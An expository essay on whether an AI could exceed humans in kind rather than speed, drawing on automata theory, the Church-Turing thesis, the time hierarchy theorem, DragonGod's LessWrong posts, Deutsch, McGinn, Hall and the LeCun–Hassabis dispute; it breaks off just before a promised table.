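# What it means for an AI to be more powerful than humans: doing things better, or doing things humans cannot do at all

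## Two meanings of "more powerful"

An AI can be more powerful than humans in two senses. It may do what people already do, but faster, more cheaply or with fewer mistakes. Or it may do things that people could not do however long they tried. A pocket calculator does long division faster than anyone, but nobody considers it a superior mind. Writers who discuss *superintelligence*, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best human minds, often suggest something stronger than speed. They compare the future gap between AI and people with the present gap between people and chimpanzees, or even between people and ants, which cannot do algebra however much time they have.

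DragonGod flatly rejects the comparison in *Why Do People Think Humans Are Stupid*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. DragonGod argues that no mind can be more powerful than the human brain in the way that a Turing machine is more powerful than a finite automaton (two idealised computers, explained below). Other minds might think faster, hold more in working memory or recall more accurately, but they could not learn anything that a person with pen and paper or a laptop could not. DragonGod holds that a change of kind occurred somewhere between the honeybee and the human, and expects no further one. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, likewise calls the gap in understanding and technology between chimps and modern humans a zero-to-one difference that cannot happen twice.

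DragonGod's follow-up post, *Are Human Brains Universal*, comes closer to a definition. It proposes that the power of a cognitive architecture is the class of "real world" problems that the architecture "can learn within a finite time". Speed doesn't matter under this definition, so a problem counts whether a mind needs a second or a thousand years to learn it. The post also calls a mind *universal* if it can eventually learn any natural, real-world domain that another agent can learn, though DragonGod admits to having no rigorous version of this. If human brains are universal in that sense, nothing is more powerful than they are, because no other agent could learn a problem that they can't. This follows from the two definitions, so the dispute is about whether human brains are universal.

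The comparison with machines does a lot of the persuading here, and it has an exact meaning in the theory of computation.

### What a finite automaton cannot do

*Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems* (Rabin and Scott, 1959) describes a finite automaton as a black box that answers "yes" or "no" to questions typed in one symbol at a time. The automaton has a finite set of internal states, a starting state, a table that gives the next state for every combination of current state and incoming symbol, and a list of the states that count as "yes". It reads the string of symbols from left to right, updates its state from the table at each symbol, and stops when the string ends. Its answer depends only on its final state. It can have billions of states, as long as the number is finite and stays fixed as the strings get longer.

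A machine can answer some questions about strings of any length with very few states. For example, it needs only two states, "even" and "odd", to tell whether a string contains an even number of symbols, because it can switch between them each time it reads a symbol.

A different question is whether a run of opening brackets is as long as the run of closing brackets that follows it. A machine with only three states cannot always answer this correctly. Suppose it reads zero, one, two or three opening brackets, starting afresh each time. There are four beginnings and only three states, so at least two beginnings must leave the machine in the same state, just as at least two of four pigeons must share a hole if there are only three holes (the *pigeonhole principle*). Suppose those two beginnings are one opening bracket and three. If a single closing bracket follows, the right answer is "yes"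 for the string with one opening bracket and "no" for the string with three. But the machine reads the same symbol from the same state in both cases, so it gives the same answer and is wrong about one of the strings.

The same argument works for any number of states. If a machine has *r* states, at least two of the *r* + 1 beginnings with zero to *r* opening brackets must leave it in the same state. It then gives the same answer for both when the same closing brackets follow, even though those brackets correctly complete only one of them. Making the machine faster does not help, and neither does adding states, since a larger machine fails in the same way on longer strings. Rabin and Scott prove the result for a row of zeros, then a one, then an equal row of zeros, and they also give a second proof. If a machine with *r* states accepts a string of *r* or more symbols, it must have passed through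 some state twice, so it would also accept the string with the stretch between those two visits repeated any number of times. But repeating a stretch of a correctly matched bracket string always spoils the match.

A Turing machine can compare the brackets, although it too has only finitely many states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes it as working on an infinite tape of squares, each holding one symbol, which it can both read and write. The machine crosses out one opening bracket, moves right to the first closing bracket not yet crossed out, crosses that out, moves back, and repeats. If both kinds run out together, the answer is "yes". The same short table of rules works for six brackets or six million because the machine records its progress on the tape rather than in its internal states.

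The theory also shows that some improvements make no difference to what a machine can do. Rabin and Scott prove that a one-way automaton can match one that moves back and forth along the string and rereads it, as long as the machine cannot write. They prove the same for *nondeterministic* automata, which may have several permitted moves at each step and accept a string if any sequence of choices leads to "yes". These machines often need far fewer states than ordinary ones, but for every nondeterministic machine with *n* states, the paper constructs an ordinary machine that accepts exactly the same strings. The new machine has one state for each subset of the original states, or 2ⁿ in all, so a machine with 20 states becomes one with about a million.

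In this purely mathematical case, both kinds of machine can do the same things, but one can need far fewer states. If the number of states is limited, that kind can do some things the other cannot.

### Simulation, and when one machine is stronger

Computer scientists usually compare machines by *simulation*. Machine A simulates machine B if, for every input to B, encoding the input, running A on it and decoding the result gives B's answer. If A computes *f* and B computes *g*, then A simulates B through an encoding ρ when *g* = ρ⁻¹ ∘ *f* ∘ ρ. The encoding must give different inputs different codes.

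One way to compare two machines is to check whether one computes every function the other does, and more. Another is to check whether one can simulate the other when inputs and outputs may be encoded. *Comparing Computational Power* (Boker and Dershowitz, 2005) shows why the two tests cannot be mixed. Suppose a device handles only even numbers and returns every odd number unchanged. It computes only a small part of what a general computer can, so it is strictly weaker by the first test. But if every input is doubled and every result halved, the device can do whatever the general computer does, so the second test rates them equal. Anyone who switches between the tests can "prove" that a model of computation is stronger than itself. The paper therefore calls model A strictly more powerful than model B only if A can simulate B under some encoding while B cannot simulate A under any.

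Two features of this definition bear on the argument about minds. Boker and Dershowitz expressly set aside how long a computation takes, and they allow free translation between different ways of posing a task. Free translation is harmless in mathematics, but for people and AI systems somebody has to do the translating, which may be most of the work.

### The Church-Turing thesis

DragonGod's argument depends on the Turing machine being the upper limit of what can be computed. Mathematics alone does not establish this limit, because theorists can define "hypercomputational" models that compute more. The reason for accepting it is the *Church-Turing thesis*, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing reached independently in 1936. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, a common formulation is that a Turing machine can carry out every effective computation.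 A method is effective if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, gives the result in finitely many steps when followed without error, requires no insight or ingenuity, and could be carried out by a person with only paper and pencil.

There is strong evidence for the thesis, though it is not a theorem because one side of it is an informal idea. Every effectively calculable function that anyone has examined has turned out to be computable by a Turing machine. Logicians have also tried many times to define calculability exactly, from quite different starting points, and all their definitions pick out the same class of functions. Turing argued that a clerk who calculates by rote can distinguish only finitely many symbols, take in only so much of the page at once, and be in only finitely many relevant "states of mind", so a machine with a tape can do the clerk's work. Conversely, a person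 can work through any Turing machine's instructions by hand.

This gives some support to a remark in DragonGod's first post: "If it's computable, then a human can learn to compute it". With enough paper and patience, a person can execute any program. But the thesis is about carrying out a method by rote, not about whether the person could have found the method or would understand what it achieves. Someone who spent ages working through a chess program's instructions with a pencil would play exactly as well as the program and might learn nothing about chess. DragonGod refers variously to *computing*, *learning*, *grasping* and *solving*, but the thesis is directly about only computing.

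DragonGod considers a similar problem with insects. If the ability to run any program were enough, an ant's brain might qualify too, and universality would no longer separate people from ants. DragonGod answers that an ant's hardware may be a universal computer, but its software is not a universal learner, because one cannot teach an ant to carry out arbitrary programs, whereas people learn to do so and invented the idea. This distinction is reasonable, but it makes the claim about human minds depend on a notion of learning that has no equivalent of the Church-Turing thesis, which decades of converging definitions support.

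Even rote work that a person could do in principle can take too long in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the truth table, which tests whether a logical formula is true under every assignment of true and false to its variables. A person could in principle apply it to any formula of the propositional calculus, but the number of rows doubles with each extra variable. At one row a second, a formula with thirty variables would take about 34 years, and one with fifty would take about 36 million years.

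### Real minds have finite memory

No physical object has an infinite tape. Rabin and Scott took up finite automata because they considered the Turing machine too general to model actual computers accurately, since nobody can say in advance how much tape a calculation will need. Brains are finite too. Harvey Mudd College's course notes, *Turing Machines*, explain that Turing 's argument that a person has only finitely many states of mind starts from this fact. The notes call this perhaps the least convincing of his arguments, though not obviously wrong. One commenter under DragonGod's post concluded that nothing finite is a universal computer, since some programs will always be too big for it.

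Strictly speaking, then, every human brain and every data centre is a finite automaton, so the contrast DragonGod relies on does not separate any two things that exist. An automaton with enough states can also recognise any finite collection of strings. If nobody ever meets a bracket string longer than a million symbols, some finite automaton gives the right answer every time, so on a limited set of tasks the difference in kind becomes a difference in how many states the automaton has.

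The idealisation is still useful for describing how a system improves when it gets more room. A finite automaton needs at least 1,001 states to handle up to a thousand opening brackets, and someone has to build a new machine with a longer table to handle two thousand. A person with a pencil can keep using the same rules and needs only more paper. This is probably the best reading of what DragonGod has in mind. A chimpanzee given a notebook and a library will not get further with physics, but on DragonGod's view there is no fixed point at which a person given them must stop. Whether that is true of people is an empirical question about human learning, which the mathematics of tapes cannot settle.

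### Range, efficiency and the terms of comparison

Once memory and time are finite, a claim about what an agent "can do" is incomplete without its *resource budget*, which is the time, memory, money and tools it may use to attempt a task. An agent's *range* is the set of tasks it can do at all, with or without a stated budget. *Effectiveness* is how reliably and how well it does a task, and *efficiency* is how little time, energy, money or data it needs for a given result. One agent *dominates* another if it can do everything the other can, and something more. In most pairs, neither agent dominates. For example, a plumber and a tax lawyer can each do things the other cannot.

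One agent can be more efficient than another but have a narrower range. Swift and Broad, for example, are two invented agents with no time limit. The percentages are their success rates.

| Task | Swift | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| Add up 100 figures | 1 second, 99.9% | 5 minutes, 95% |
| Translate a page of French | 2 seconds, 99% | 1 hour, 90% |
| Check a short proof | 10 seconds, 98% | 3 hours, 90% |
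| Design a bridge for an unfamiliar site | never succeeds | 6 months, 80% |

Swift is 300 to 1,800 times as fast as Broad on every task that both can do, and it makes fewer mistakes. Swift is therefore well ahead if power is measured by efficiency or effectiveness on the shared tasks. But Broad can do everything Swift can, plus the bridge, so Broad dominates and is the more powerful agent under DragonGod's definition, which compares range rather than speed. The ranking by range also depends on the time budget. If each agent has only one minute per task, Swift can do three of the four tasks and Broad can do none.

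The phrase "can do at all" also requires a choice about how much success is enough. A monkey at a typewriter would eventually produce the works of Shakespeare, but nobody would say that the monkey can write *Hamlet*. To exclude such blind luck, *Are Human Brains Universal* uses a limit of what people could accomplish within the expected lifetime of the universe. This limit differs from the "finite time" of the formal definition, and a commenter raised a case where the difference matters. Suppose that an AI takes a sizeable fraction of the universe's lifespan to solve one enormous instance of a problem at which it excels. Slower humans would run out of time. DragonGod, who wrote the post, conceded that this might make the AI more powerful than humans by the stated definition, but added that it did not *feel* more powerful, only more efficient. Even under a very generous time limit, then, an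 AI that is merely faster than humans can count as able to do something they cannot.

Whether an AI is more powerful than humans can depend on the *comparison class*, the set of humans against which one measures it, which may be one person, a person with tools, or a whole society. The first of DragonGod's posts starts with the median human and adds phones and laptops, while the second considers human civilisation as a whole. No individual has mastered all of law, chemistry and rocket science, so an AI that had mastered them all would exceed any one person's range, but perhaps not civilisation's. If the class includes whatever tools people can build, the question becomes trivial, as another commenter noticed, because people who build an AI and give it a problem have, in that sense, solved the problem themselves. DragonGod avoids this by counting only what civilisation could achieve without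 developing human-level general AI. Ordinary computers still count as human tools, which makes the human range much larger than anything a brain could manage with paper alone.

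## Whether the human mind is already universal

The case for saying that no AI could ever think what people cannot think has four steps:

1. No mind, natural or artificial, can compute anything that a Turing machine cannot.
2. A person with enough pens, paper and time can carry out the steps of any Turing machine.
3. Whatever a person can carry out, a person can in principle do or understand.
4. So no AI has a wider range of thought than people have.

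Most of the disagreement is about whether carrying out a computation amounts to doing or understanding something. But the claim that people can carry out any computation also needs defending, because real people make mistakes and die.

### Can a person carry out any computation?

It is fairly safe to assume that AI cannot compute anything a Turing machine cannot. Today's AI systems run on digital computers, and a Turing machine can do whatever those computers do, however slowly. Quantum computers would not change this, since they solve some problems much faster but compute the same functions. Nobody has proved that brains have the same limit. But if brains could do more, people would have abilities that digital AI lacks, so this doubt does not support the view that AI could do things humans cannot do at all.

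Turing showed in 1936 that a single machine can do the work of all the others, hence the word "universal". Its tape holds a list of another machine's rules, followed by that machine's input. At each step, the universal machine looks up the rule that applies and carries it out. A person who can look up rules and write symbols can do the same, and needs no new skill for each new list of rules.

People are not very accurate, though. One forum commenter, who had emulated a Turing machine for a class, doubted that even a massive team could do it reliably. Suppose a clerk gets each step wrong 5% of the time. A thousand-step calculation would then be free of mistakes about once in 20 billion trillion attempts. If eleven clerks instead do each step separately and accept the majority's answer, the majority is wrong only about six times in a million, so the whole calculation succeeds more than 99%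 of the time. Longer calculations need more clerks, but the number grows only with the logarithm of the length. This works if the clerks' mistakes are independent, but not if they all misread the same smudged symbol.

A calculation can continue after the person who began it dies. Turing pointed out that a clerk can stop at any moment and leave a note explaining exactly how to continue, so that another clerk can take over. But if the work takes several generations of clerks, an institution is doing the computing, and the comparison is no longer between an AI and a person.

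### Following a procedure, finding one and understanding one

Another commenter imagined giving a monkey an extremely fast universal computer. The monkey would know that it wanted things such as unlimited bananas, but not how to use the computer to get them. People who have a computer but lack the right program are in a milder version of the same position. One of DragonGod's readers asked whether any human can predict a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. Given a printout of AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that does this, a person could in principle work through the prediction by hand. Before AlphaFold existed, biologists had plenty of computing power but could not predict protein shapes nearly as well.

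Brute-force search can find programs without any insight. It generates every possible program in order of length, runs each for a while, and keeps the first that passes a test. Given unlimited time, this finds any program whose results somebody can check. But there are 2³⁰⁰ programs of 300 bits, or about 38 characters of text, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and most useful programs are much longer. Such a search works only in principle, so it cannot be what makes human minds special.

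A person can also execute a program without understanding what it does. In 1980, the philosopher John Searle described a man in a room who receives questions in Chinese, follows an English rulebook for manipulating the characters, and sends out sensible Chinese answers without understanding a word. Searle used the example to argue that computers do not understand language, but it applies equally to a person who works through an AI's program with a pencil. Some philosophers reply that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese, even though the man doesn't. Even if they are right, their reply doesn't support the universality argument, because the person still wouldn't understand.

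People also understand calculations that they could never carry out. Nobody could write out 7 raised to the power 10¹⁰⁰ in full, but its last digit must be 1, because the last digits of the powers of 7 repeat in the cycle 7, 9, 3, 1, and 10¹⁰⁰ is a multiple of four. Understanding a calculation in this sense means finding a short way to reach the answer. Being able to run any program doesn't guarantee that a person will find one, or that one exists. A reader of DragonGod's second post gave the example of the board game Go, where sometimes the only good answer to why one move beats another is "Because AlphaGo says so" (AlphaGo is DeepMind's Go program). There may be an explanation that is too large for a person to grasp, or there may equally be no explanation apart from the search itself, in which case AlphaGo doesn't have one either.

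### Deutsch's universal explainers and McGinn's closed minds

The physicist David Deutsch, who helped found quantum computing, distinguishes computing from understanding. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can come to explain anything that can be explained. He was answering the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that human brains might be unable to understand parts of reality, just as chimpanzees can't understand quantum theory.

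Deutsch argues against Rees that we can use computers to make up for any shortfall in our brains' speed or memory, as we have long done with pencil and paper. If Rees means a shortfall that no amount of computing could remedy, Deutsch thinks he is claiming that the world cannot be explained, which is "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural". Deutsch concludes that a true AI would be another general-purpose explainer, and in that sense a person, with no qualitative advantage over humans. He presents some of this as a guess, including the idea that the abilities that make up a person all arrived in a single jump.

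Jumps to universality do happen in other areas, such as number notation. Tally marks are impractical for large numbers, while ten digits and a rule about position are enough to write any whole number. But one of DragonGod's readers noticed that such universality is relative to a domain. A notation that can write every whole number may be unable to write a fraction, and mathematicians have since extended numbers several times in ways the notation's inventors had not considered. People could likewise be universal explainers of everything they have met so far without being able to explain everything.

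The philosopher Colin McGinn rejects the choice that Deutsch offers. His 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* introduces the idea of *cognitive closure*. A type of mind is closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property or theory. McGinn thinks that human minds are closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. He argues that we know consciousness through introspection, which reveals nothing about brain tissue, while we know the brain through the senses, which reveal only things laid out in space, and reasoning from these leads only to more things of that sort. He still insists that the property exists and is perfectly natural.

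If McGinn is right, a mind that forms concepts differently could understand something that people never will. That thing would still be part of nature, just as electricity is even though no dog will understand it. Deutsch's second option equates "cannot be explained to us" with "cannot be explained", which is the point in dispute. McGinn's argument has a similar gap. People cannot picture a four-dimensional object, yet mathematicians represent such objects, predict their properties and get better at it with practice. If a limit on what we can picture does not stop us from building a theory, a limit on introspection and the senses might not either.

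It is hard to see what evidence would settle whether the human mind is already universal. A reader of DragonGod's first post asked what a human would observe if there were something no human could grasp. If people could state the problem, they would see it go unsolved, just as they would if it were solvable but very hard. DragonGod expects that human language could describe any such problem, but concedes that being able to describe a problem doesn't guarantee being able to solve it.

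### Hall's argument from the scientific community

In *Self-improving AI* (2007), J. Storrs Hall gives "universality" a third meaning. He asks whether there is a level of learning ability at which a program can keep improving itself without limit, much as there is a level of computing ability at which a machine can run any program. Being able to build an equal would not be enough, because people might create an AI as intelligent as themselves, and that AI might create another, without intelligence ever increasing.

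Hall first sets out the case against the human mind being universal. Chimpanzees learn a good deal, but they will never build a chimp-level AI. The same may be true of people, who learn quickly in childhood and then settle into a stable adult understanding of the world. By 2007, when Hall was writing, attempts to build self-improving programs had also failed for fifty years. The most promising, AM and Eurisko, by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, worked well at first and then stopped making progress. Hall added that research on programs that write programs had mostly died out. That is no longer true, so this part of the case has weakened.

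His other objection concerns *inductive bias*, a learner's built-in preference for some patterns over others. Anyone who sees 2, 4, 6 and expects 8 relies on a preference for simple rules, since infinitely many other rules fit those numbers. A strong bias makes learning fast but confines it to patterns that suit the bias. Any learner fast enough to be useful would therefore be limited in what it could learn.

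On the other side, Hall points out that living cells copy themselves although no factory can, and that evolution kept producing new structures beyond single-celled life. He also thinks the difference between humans and chimpanzees is too large to explain without a qualitative change. But he finds the scientific community the most compelling evidence. A single scientist forms long-term memories slowly, grows old, and may become too attached to one way of seeing things. A community has none of these limits, because its members have many different biases and sooner or later somebody's bias fits the problem. Hall sees no upper bound on what science can learn, and he thinks a machine could imitate a whole community of human-level minds. He concludes that universal learning is possible and that humanity is already an example of it.

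The evidence that the human mind is universal is a few centuries of scientific success, which is not long enough to rule out a limit on what humans can understand. The variety of people's biases cannot fully explain that success. A large and varied community of chimpanzees still does no physics, so individual humans must have something that chimpanzees lack.

Hall is much less sure about individuals. He suggests that the average person may be "just below the level of universality", with research scientists above it. As a rough estimate, he takes a research scientist to need an IQ of about 140. He notes that roughly one person in a hundred becomes a scientist or engineer, and warns that IQ tests do not measure the ability to innovate. He also reports the common view that Leonardo da Vinci, Newton and Einstein saw things that ordinary people could not have seen however long they took. If Hall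 is right that individual people differ in range, an AI of Einstein's ability could do things that most of them cannot do at all, though humanity as a whole would have the same range as the AI.

### No learner is the best possible

Hall also appeals to a mathematical ideal of learning devised by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Solomonoff's method considers every program that could have produced the data so far, halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, and combines the programs' weighted predictions. Hall notes that this method detects any regularity in any string of symbols. No computer can run it exactly, but he sees no barrier to better and better approximations.

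A footnote in Hall's paper hints at why the ideal has to be incomputable, and the reason counts against the view that human learning is already as powerful as learning can be. For any learner that runs on a computer and predicts the next digit in a string of 0s and 1s, a programmer could write a program that contains a copy of the learner, works out its prediction at each step, and prints the other digit. The resulting string follows an exact rule, but the learner gets every digit wrong.

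A second learner can do better by running a copy of the first and, at each step, using either the first learner's prediction or its opposite, whichever has been right more often so far. It eventually masters every string that the first learner masters, as well as the string that always defeats the first. The second learner therefore dominates the first, and its advantage has nothing to do with speed. The method that produces a string defeating the first learner also produces one that defeats the second, and so on without end.

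If a person with notes and a laptop is a computable system, there are computable strings whose pattern that person would never learn from examples, though some other learner would. In principle, then, no human or AI can learn everything computable. These strings are contrived, because each depends on an exact copy of the learner that fails on it. DragonGod's definition probably excludes them, since it covers only natural, real-world domains. A person could also calculate such a string by hand if given the program that prints it, so the failure is in finding the rule. It is unknown whether any pattern that people care about is out of their reach in this way.

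### Where the threshold would be

DragonGod answered the objection about ants by saying that people, unlike ants, can learn to run arbitrary programs. This implies a threshold of learning somewhere between insects and people, and several readers of the first post tried to find it.

One reader asked whether a person with an IQ of 70, 80 or 90 could understand anything given enough time, and doubted that everybody would invent quantum physics given eternal youth and a laptop. If universality is all or nothing, at some point a small increase in ability turns a limited learner into an unlimited one, and any further increase only saves time. If it comes in degrees, a mind more universal than the cleverest human's may be possible.

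Many people give up on mathematics or programming for good, but their failure doesn't show whether they were incapable or only slow, because they have had bad teachers, other interests and at most a few decades to try. Another reader suspected that nearly anyone could learn nearly any topic, but that some would take so long they would get bored first. Nobody can run the experiment that would settle this.

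The reader who asked about IQ also proposed a thought experiment. A powerful being puts you in a simulated universe with eternal youth, limitless resources and everything humanity has ever written, and asks you to find the way out. It says a superintelligence would notice the solution quickly. You may invite other people to help, as long as none of them is smarter than you. The reader asked whether you would be certain to escape eventually. Someone who replied admitted that he would not be certain, and proposed instead to have as many children as possible and found a society. His answer is much the same as Hall's position that a community can do things its individual members cannot.

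Other readers challenged the threshold by comparing humans with chimpanzees. One suggested that chimpanzees may already be universal learners, held back by short lives, limited working memory and how little effort people put into teaching them mathematics. DragonGod strongly disagreed, and it is hard to imagine a chimpanzee learning algebra. But if the suggestion were right, differences of degree would be enough to produce the gap between chimpanzees and humans, which DragonGod takes as the model of a difference in kind. It is also unclear who would have recognised the difference in advance. Another reader asked which part of DragonGod's argument a chimpanzee could not have made about ants shortly before humans appeared.

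Evolution gives some reason to think that, if minds above the threshold for universality vary in ability, humans are near the bottom. Human brains have changed little in the last 20,000 years, and civilisation arose almost at once by evolutionary standards. A commenter inferred that we are about as unintelligent as a species can be and still build a civilisation, just as the first amphibian to crawl up a beach was not the best possible land animal. DragonGod accepted that humans may be "the dumbest universal learners", but maintained that they are still universal. The evolutionary argument can't refute that claim, which is about what people can eventually learn, not how well they learn it.

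### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

Two prominent AI researchers argued about the same question in public in December 2025. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, gave an interview on The Information Bottleneck podcast, published on 15 December as *EP20* (2025). According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, which is highly specialised and only seems general to humans. His example was chess, which he said people are bad at because they can't explore the tree of possible moves fast enough or remember enough of it.

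Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argued that a general system's architecture can learn anything computable "in the Turing Machine sense", given enough time, memory and data. He said human brains and current AI models are approximate Turing machines. He also found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could have invented chess. Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, posted that Hassabis was right.

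LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely semantic. According to a report on the investment platform Webull, he conceded that the brain is Turing complete in theory, meaning that it can run any program, but called it highly inefficient for most computational problems under real constraints. The two men therefore differ mainly over how much time and memory to allow. LeCun judges a chess player by what a brain can do within the time limit of a game, while Hassabis allows as much time and memory as the task needs. But Hassabis, like DragonGod, applies a result about computing to learning, which the result does not cover.

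LeCun also makes his case mathematically. Suppose that one optic nerve has a million fibres and that each is either on or off. A simple visual task is then a rule that assigns "yes" or "no" to every pattern of fibres. Two fibres have four patterns, which allow 16 possible rules, and three fibres have eight patterns, which allow 256. A million fibres have 2 to the power of a million patterns, a number with 301,030 digits, and an arbitrary rule needs one stored answer for each pattern. If a brain can store only a million billion answers, a number with 16 digits, almost every possible visual task is out of its reach.

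The arithmetic is correct, but it applies equally to every computer anyone will ever build. Nearly all of those rules are also patternless lists of answers that nobody would want to learn. So the calculation shows that a human brain cannot cover all possible tasks, but it doesn't show that AI has any advantage.

Two months later, LeCun and three colleagues developed the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which replies directly to Hassabis and Musk. They deny confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, because they think humans have neither. They say it is "far from an obvious fact" that brains are even approximately Turing complete, which is more cautious than LeCun's concession in December. In their view, people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen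 is widely considered the greatest chess player in history, but they say he is good only by human standards, because programs that play much better are not particularly difficult to write.

Goldfeder and colleagues rely partly on the *no free lunch* theorem. If every possible problem counts equally, no search method does better on average than any other, because whatever a method gains on some problems it loses on the rest. Hassabis had accepted this as a practical constraint. Like the calculation about the optic nerve, the theorem limits machines as much as people, and it matters little if the problems we care about share some structure. Their paper also pictures human tasks and AI tasks as two overlapping regions within a much larger space, which is more relevant to the comparison with humans. In that picture neither side dominates. AI matches or exceeds people on some of what they do,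 and can also learn useful things that people cannot. This contradicts DragonGod, though the paper's examples of what people cannot do, such as beating grandmasters at chess, mostly depend on a time limit or on having no tools.

Hassabis and LeCun have continued to disagree without answering each other. Fortune (2026) reported in January that both had said, in separate remarks at Davos, that large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, so their dispute about human minds did not come from opposite views of the AI of the time. Around Google's I/O conference later that year, The Decoder contrasted Hassabis's view that humanity was in the foothills of the singularity, a hypothetical point of runaway technological progress, with LeCun's view that current language models are not intelligent. LeCun argued that the sign of real intelligence is solving new problems without prior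 training. By that test, human generality would depend on how people learn, and Turing completeness would hardly matter.

### What would follow if people are universal

If the argument succeeds, humanity can eventually understand anything an AI can. An AI's discoveries might be surprising or very long, but human scientists with enough time could follow them, and could in principle have made them. It would then be wrong to compare humans and AI to ants and humans, because ants could never understand our discoveries, however much time they had.

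This would be a result about thought, since a Turing machine only turns symbols into other symbols. Many tasks also require an agent to sense or move something at the right moment. Goldfeder and colleagues mention echolocation, which bats do far better than any human, although some blind people learn to find their way by clicking their tongues and listening for the echo. Being able to calculate a bat's flight path perfectly on paper would not enable a person to catch a moth as a bat does. People can build sonar equipment, but whether that counts as a human ability depends on which tools the comparison allows.

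Even if the human mind is universal, that would settle almost nothing about the balance of practical power between humans and AI. One of DragonGod's readers compared a medieval lord with somebody who makes gunpowder. The lord could have learned the chemistry, but he had no idea what was coming, and having a brain as universal as his opponent's would have helped him little. Another reader thought it was fair to ask whether an AI could have a thought that no human could ever understand, but that the answer had no bearing on the risks from AI. DragonGod agreed that an AI might solve in a reasonable time problems that would occupy human scientists for centuries, and accepted that the ability to think about many things at once might be a "qualitatively huge" difference.

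Hall expected that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software would run a thousand times as fast on hardware of the same cost. At that speed, it could take a university course in ten minutes and produce a human lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. He believed that such machines would differ from people only in quantity, but he still found it hard to think of one without considering it "strictly more powerful than human".

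## How a time limit turns efficiency into ability

The argument that human minds are universal depends on people having as much time as they need. Real tasks have deadlines, even if the only deadline is the end of somebody's life. A person who worked through a program by hand at one step per second, without sleeping, for 100 years would complete about 3.2 billion steps. A processor that runs a billion steps per second does the same work in about 3.2 seconds. If the processor also ran for a century, the person would need 100 billion years to complete as many steps, about seven times the age of the universe.

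One step per second is a reasonable rate for a person following a machine's instructions with a pencil, which is what the universality argument relies on. It is a poor measure of how fast brains do their own work, because billions of neurons are active at once when a person recognises a face. So the comparison applies to tasks that people can do only by imitating a machine. For those tasks, the person and the processor can finish the same programs if there is no deadline. Within a century, though, the processor can finish programs of up to 3.2 billion billion steps, and the person can finish almost none of the longer ones.

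### The time hierarchy theorem

Computational complexity theory is the study of how much time, memory and other resources it takes to solve problems. In 1965, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that a Turing machine with enough extra time can solve problems that no Turing machine can solve without it. This is the *time hierarchy theorem*, one of the field's basic results.

The theorem is about how the number of steps grows with the length of the input, *n*. DTIME(*f*(*n*)) is the set of yes-or-no problems that some Turing machine can solve in at most a fixed multiple of *f*(*n*) steps, whatever the input. Arora and Barak (2006), in *Diagonalization*, a draft textbook chapter, state the theorem as follows:

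If *f*(*n*) log *f*(*n*) = o(*g*(*n*)), then DTIME(*f*(*n*)) ⊊ DTIME(*g*(*n*)).

The first half means that *f*(*n*) log *f*(*n*), as a fraction of *g*(*n*), approaches zero as *n* grows. The symbol ⊊ means that the second set contains everything in the first, and something more. For example, machines with *n*² steps can solve every problem that machines with *n* steps can, plus some that those machines can't. The theorem also requires that a machine can compute its own time limit quickly enough to stop when the time runs out. All the usual limits, such as *n*² and 2ⁿ, meet this condition. Some artificial limits don't, and for some of those, even an enormous extension doesn't let machines solve any more problems.

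Arora and Barak prove the case of *n* steps against *n*^1.5 steps by constructing a machine, D, that disagrees with every faster machine. Like Turing's universal machine, D can simulate any other machine from a list of its rules. It works like this:

1. It takes a string *x* of length *n* and treats it as the description of a machine.
2. It simulates that machine for *n*^1.4 steps, with *x* itself as the input.
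3. If the simulated machine answers in time, D gives the opposite answer. Otherwise, D answers "no".

D stops well within *n*^1.5 steps. Suppose that some machine M solves the same problem in *cn* steps, where *c* is a constant. Simulating M takes longer than running it, because D has to keep looking up M's rules, but it takes at most *c*′*cn* log *n* steps for some other constant *c*′. On long enough inputs, *n*^1.4 is larger than this, so D has time to finish. M has descriptions that are long enough, since anyone can pad a description with useless symbols. When D receives one of these, it simulates M to the end and gives the opposite answer. M and D therefore give different answers on at least one input, so M doesn't solve the same problem after all.

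The method is called *diagonalisation* after the diagonal of a table that has a row for each machine, a column for each description, and the machine's answer in each cell. D reverses the answers along this diagonal, so it differs from every fast machine on at least one description. The program that defeats any given learner by predicting its guess and printing the other digit uses the same method.

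The theorem is a limited guide to people and AI because it concerns what happens eventually, as inputs get longer. If *c*′*c* is 100, for example, D has enough time to simulate M only when the description is longer than about 440 million symbols. D's problem is also contrived, though the theorem has consequences for more natural problems too. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011), reports that Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein showed that chess on an *n* × *n* board is as hard as any problem that a machine can solve in exponential time, meaning a number of steps that grows like 2ⁿ. The time hierarchy theorem then implies that no method can play this game perfectly in *polynomial* time, which grows like *n*, *n*² or another fixed power of *n*.

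More importantly, the theorem doesn't cover constant speed-ups, because an engineer can make a Turing machine several times as fast by storing several symbols in each square of its tape. But an AI that runs a million times as fast as a person has a constant speed-up over that person.

For a deadline in seconds or years, a simpler argument is enough. To tell whether a string has an even number of symbols, a machine must read all of them. A machine that can take only 3.2 billion steps before the deadline will fail on a string of 4 billion symbols, while a fast enough machine of the same design will succeed. The faster machine can also do everything the slower one can, so it can do strictly more. This argument doesn't show how much more, which depends on the task.

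### What a millionfold speed-up buys

Suppose a machine uses the same method as the person but takes a million steps per second instead of one. The table shows the largest input each can handle in a century.

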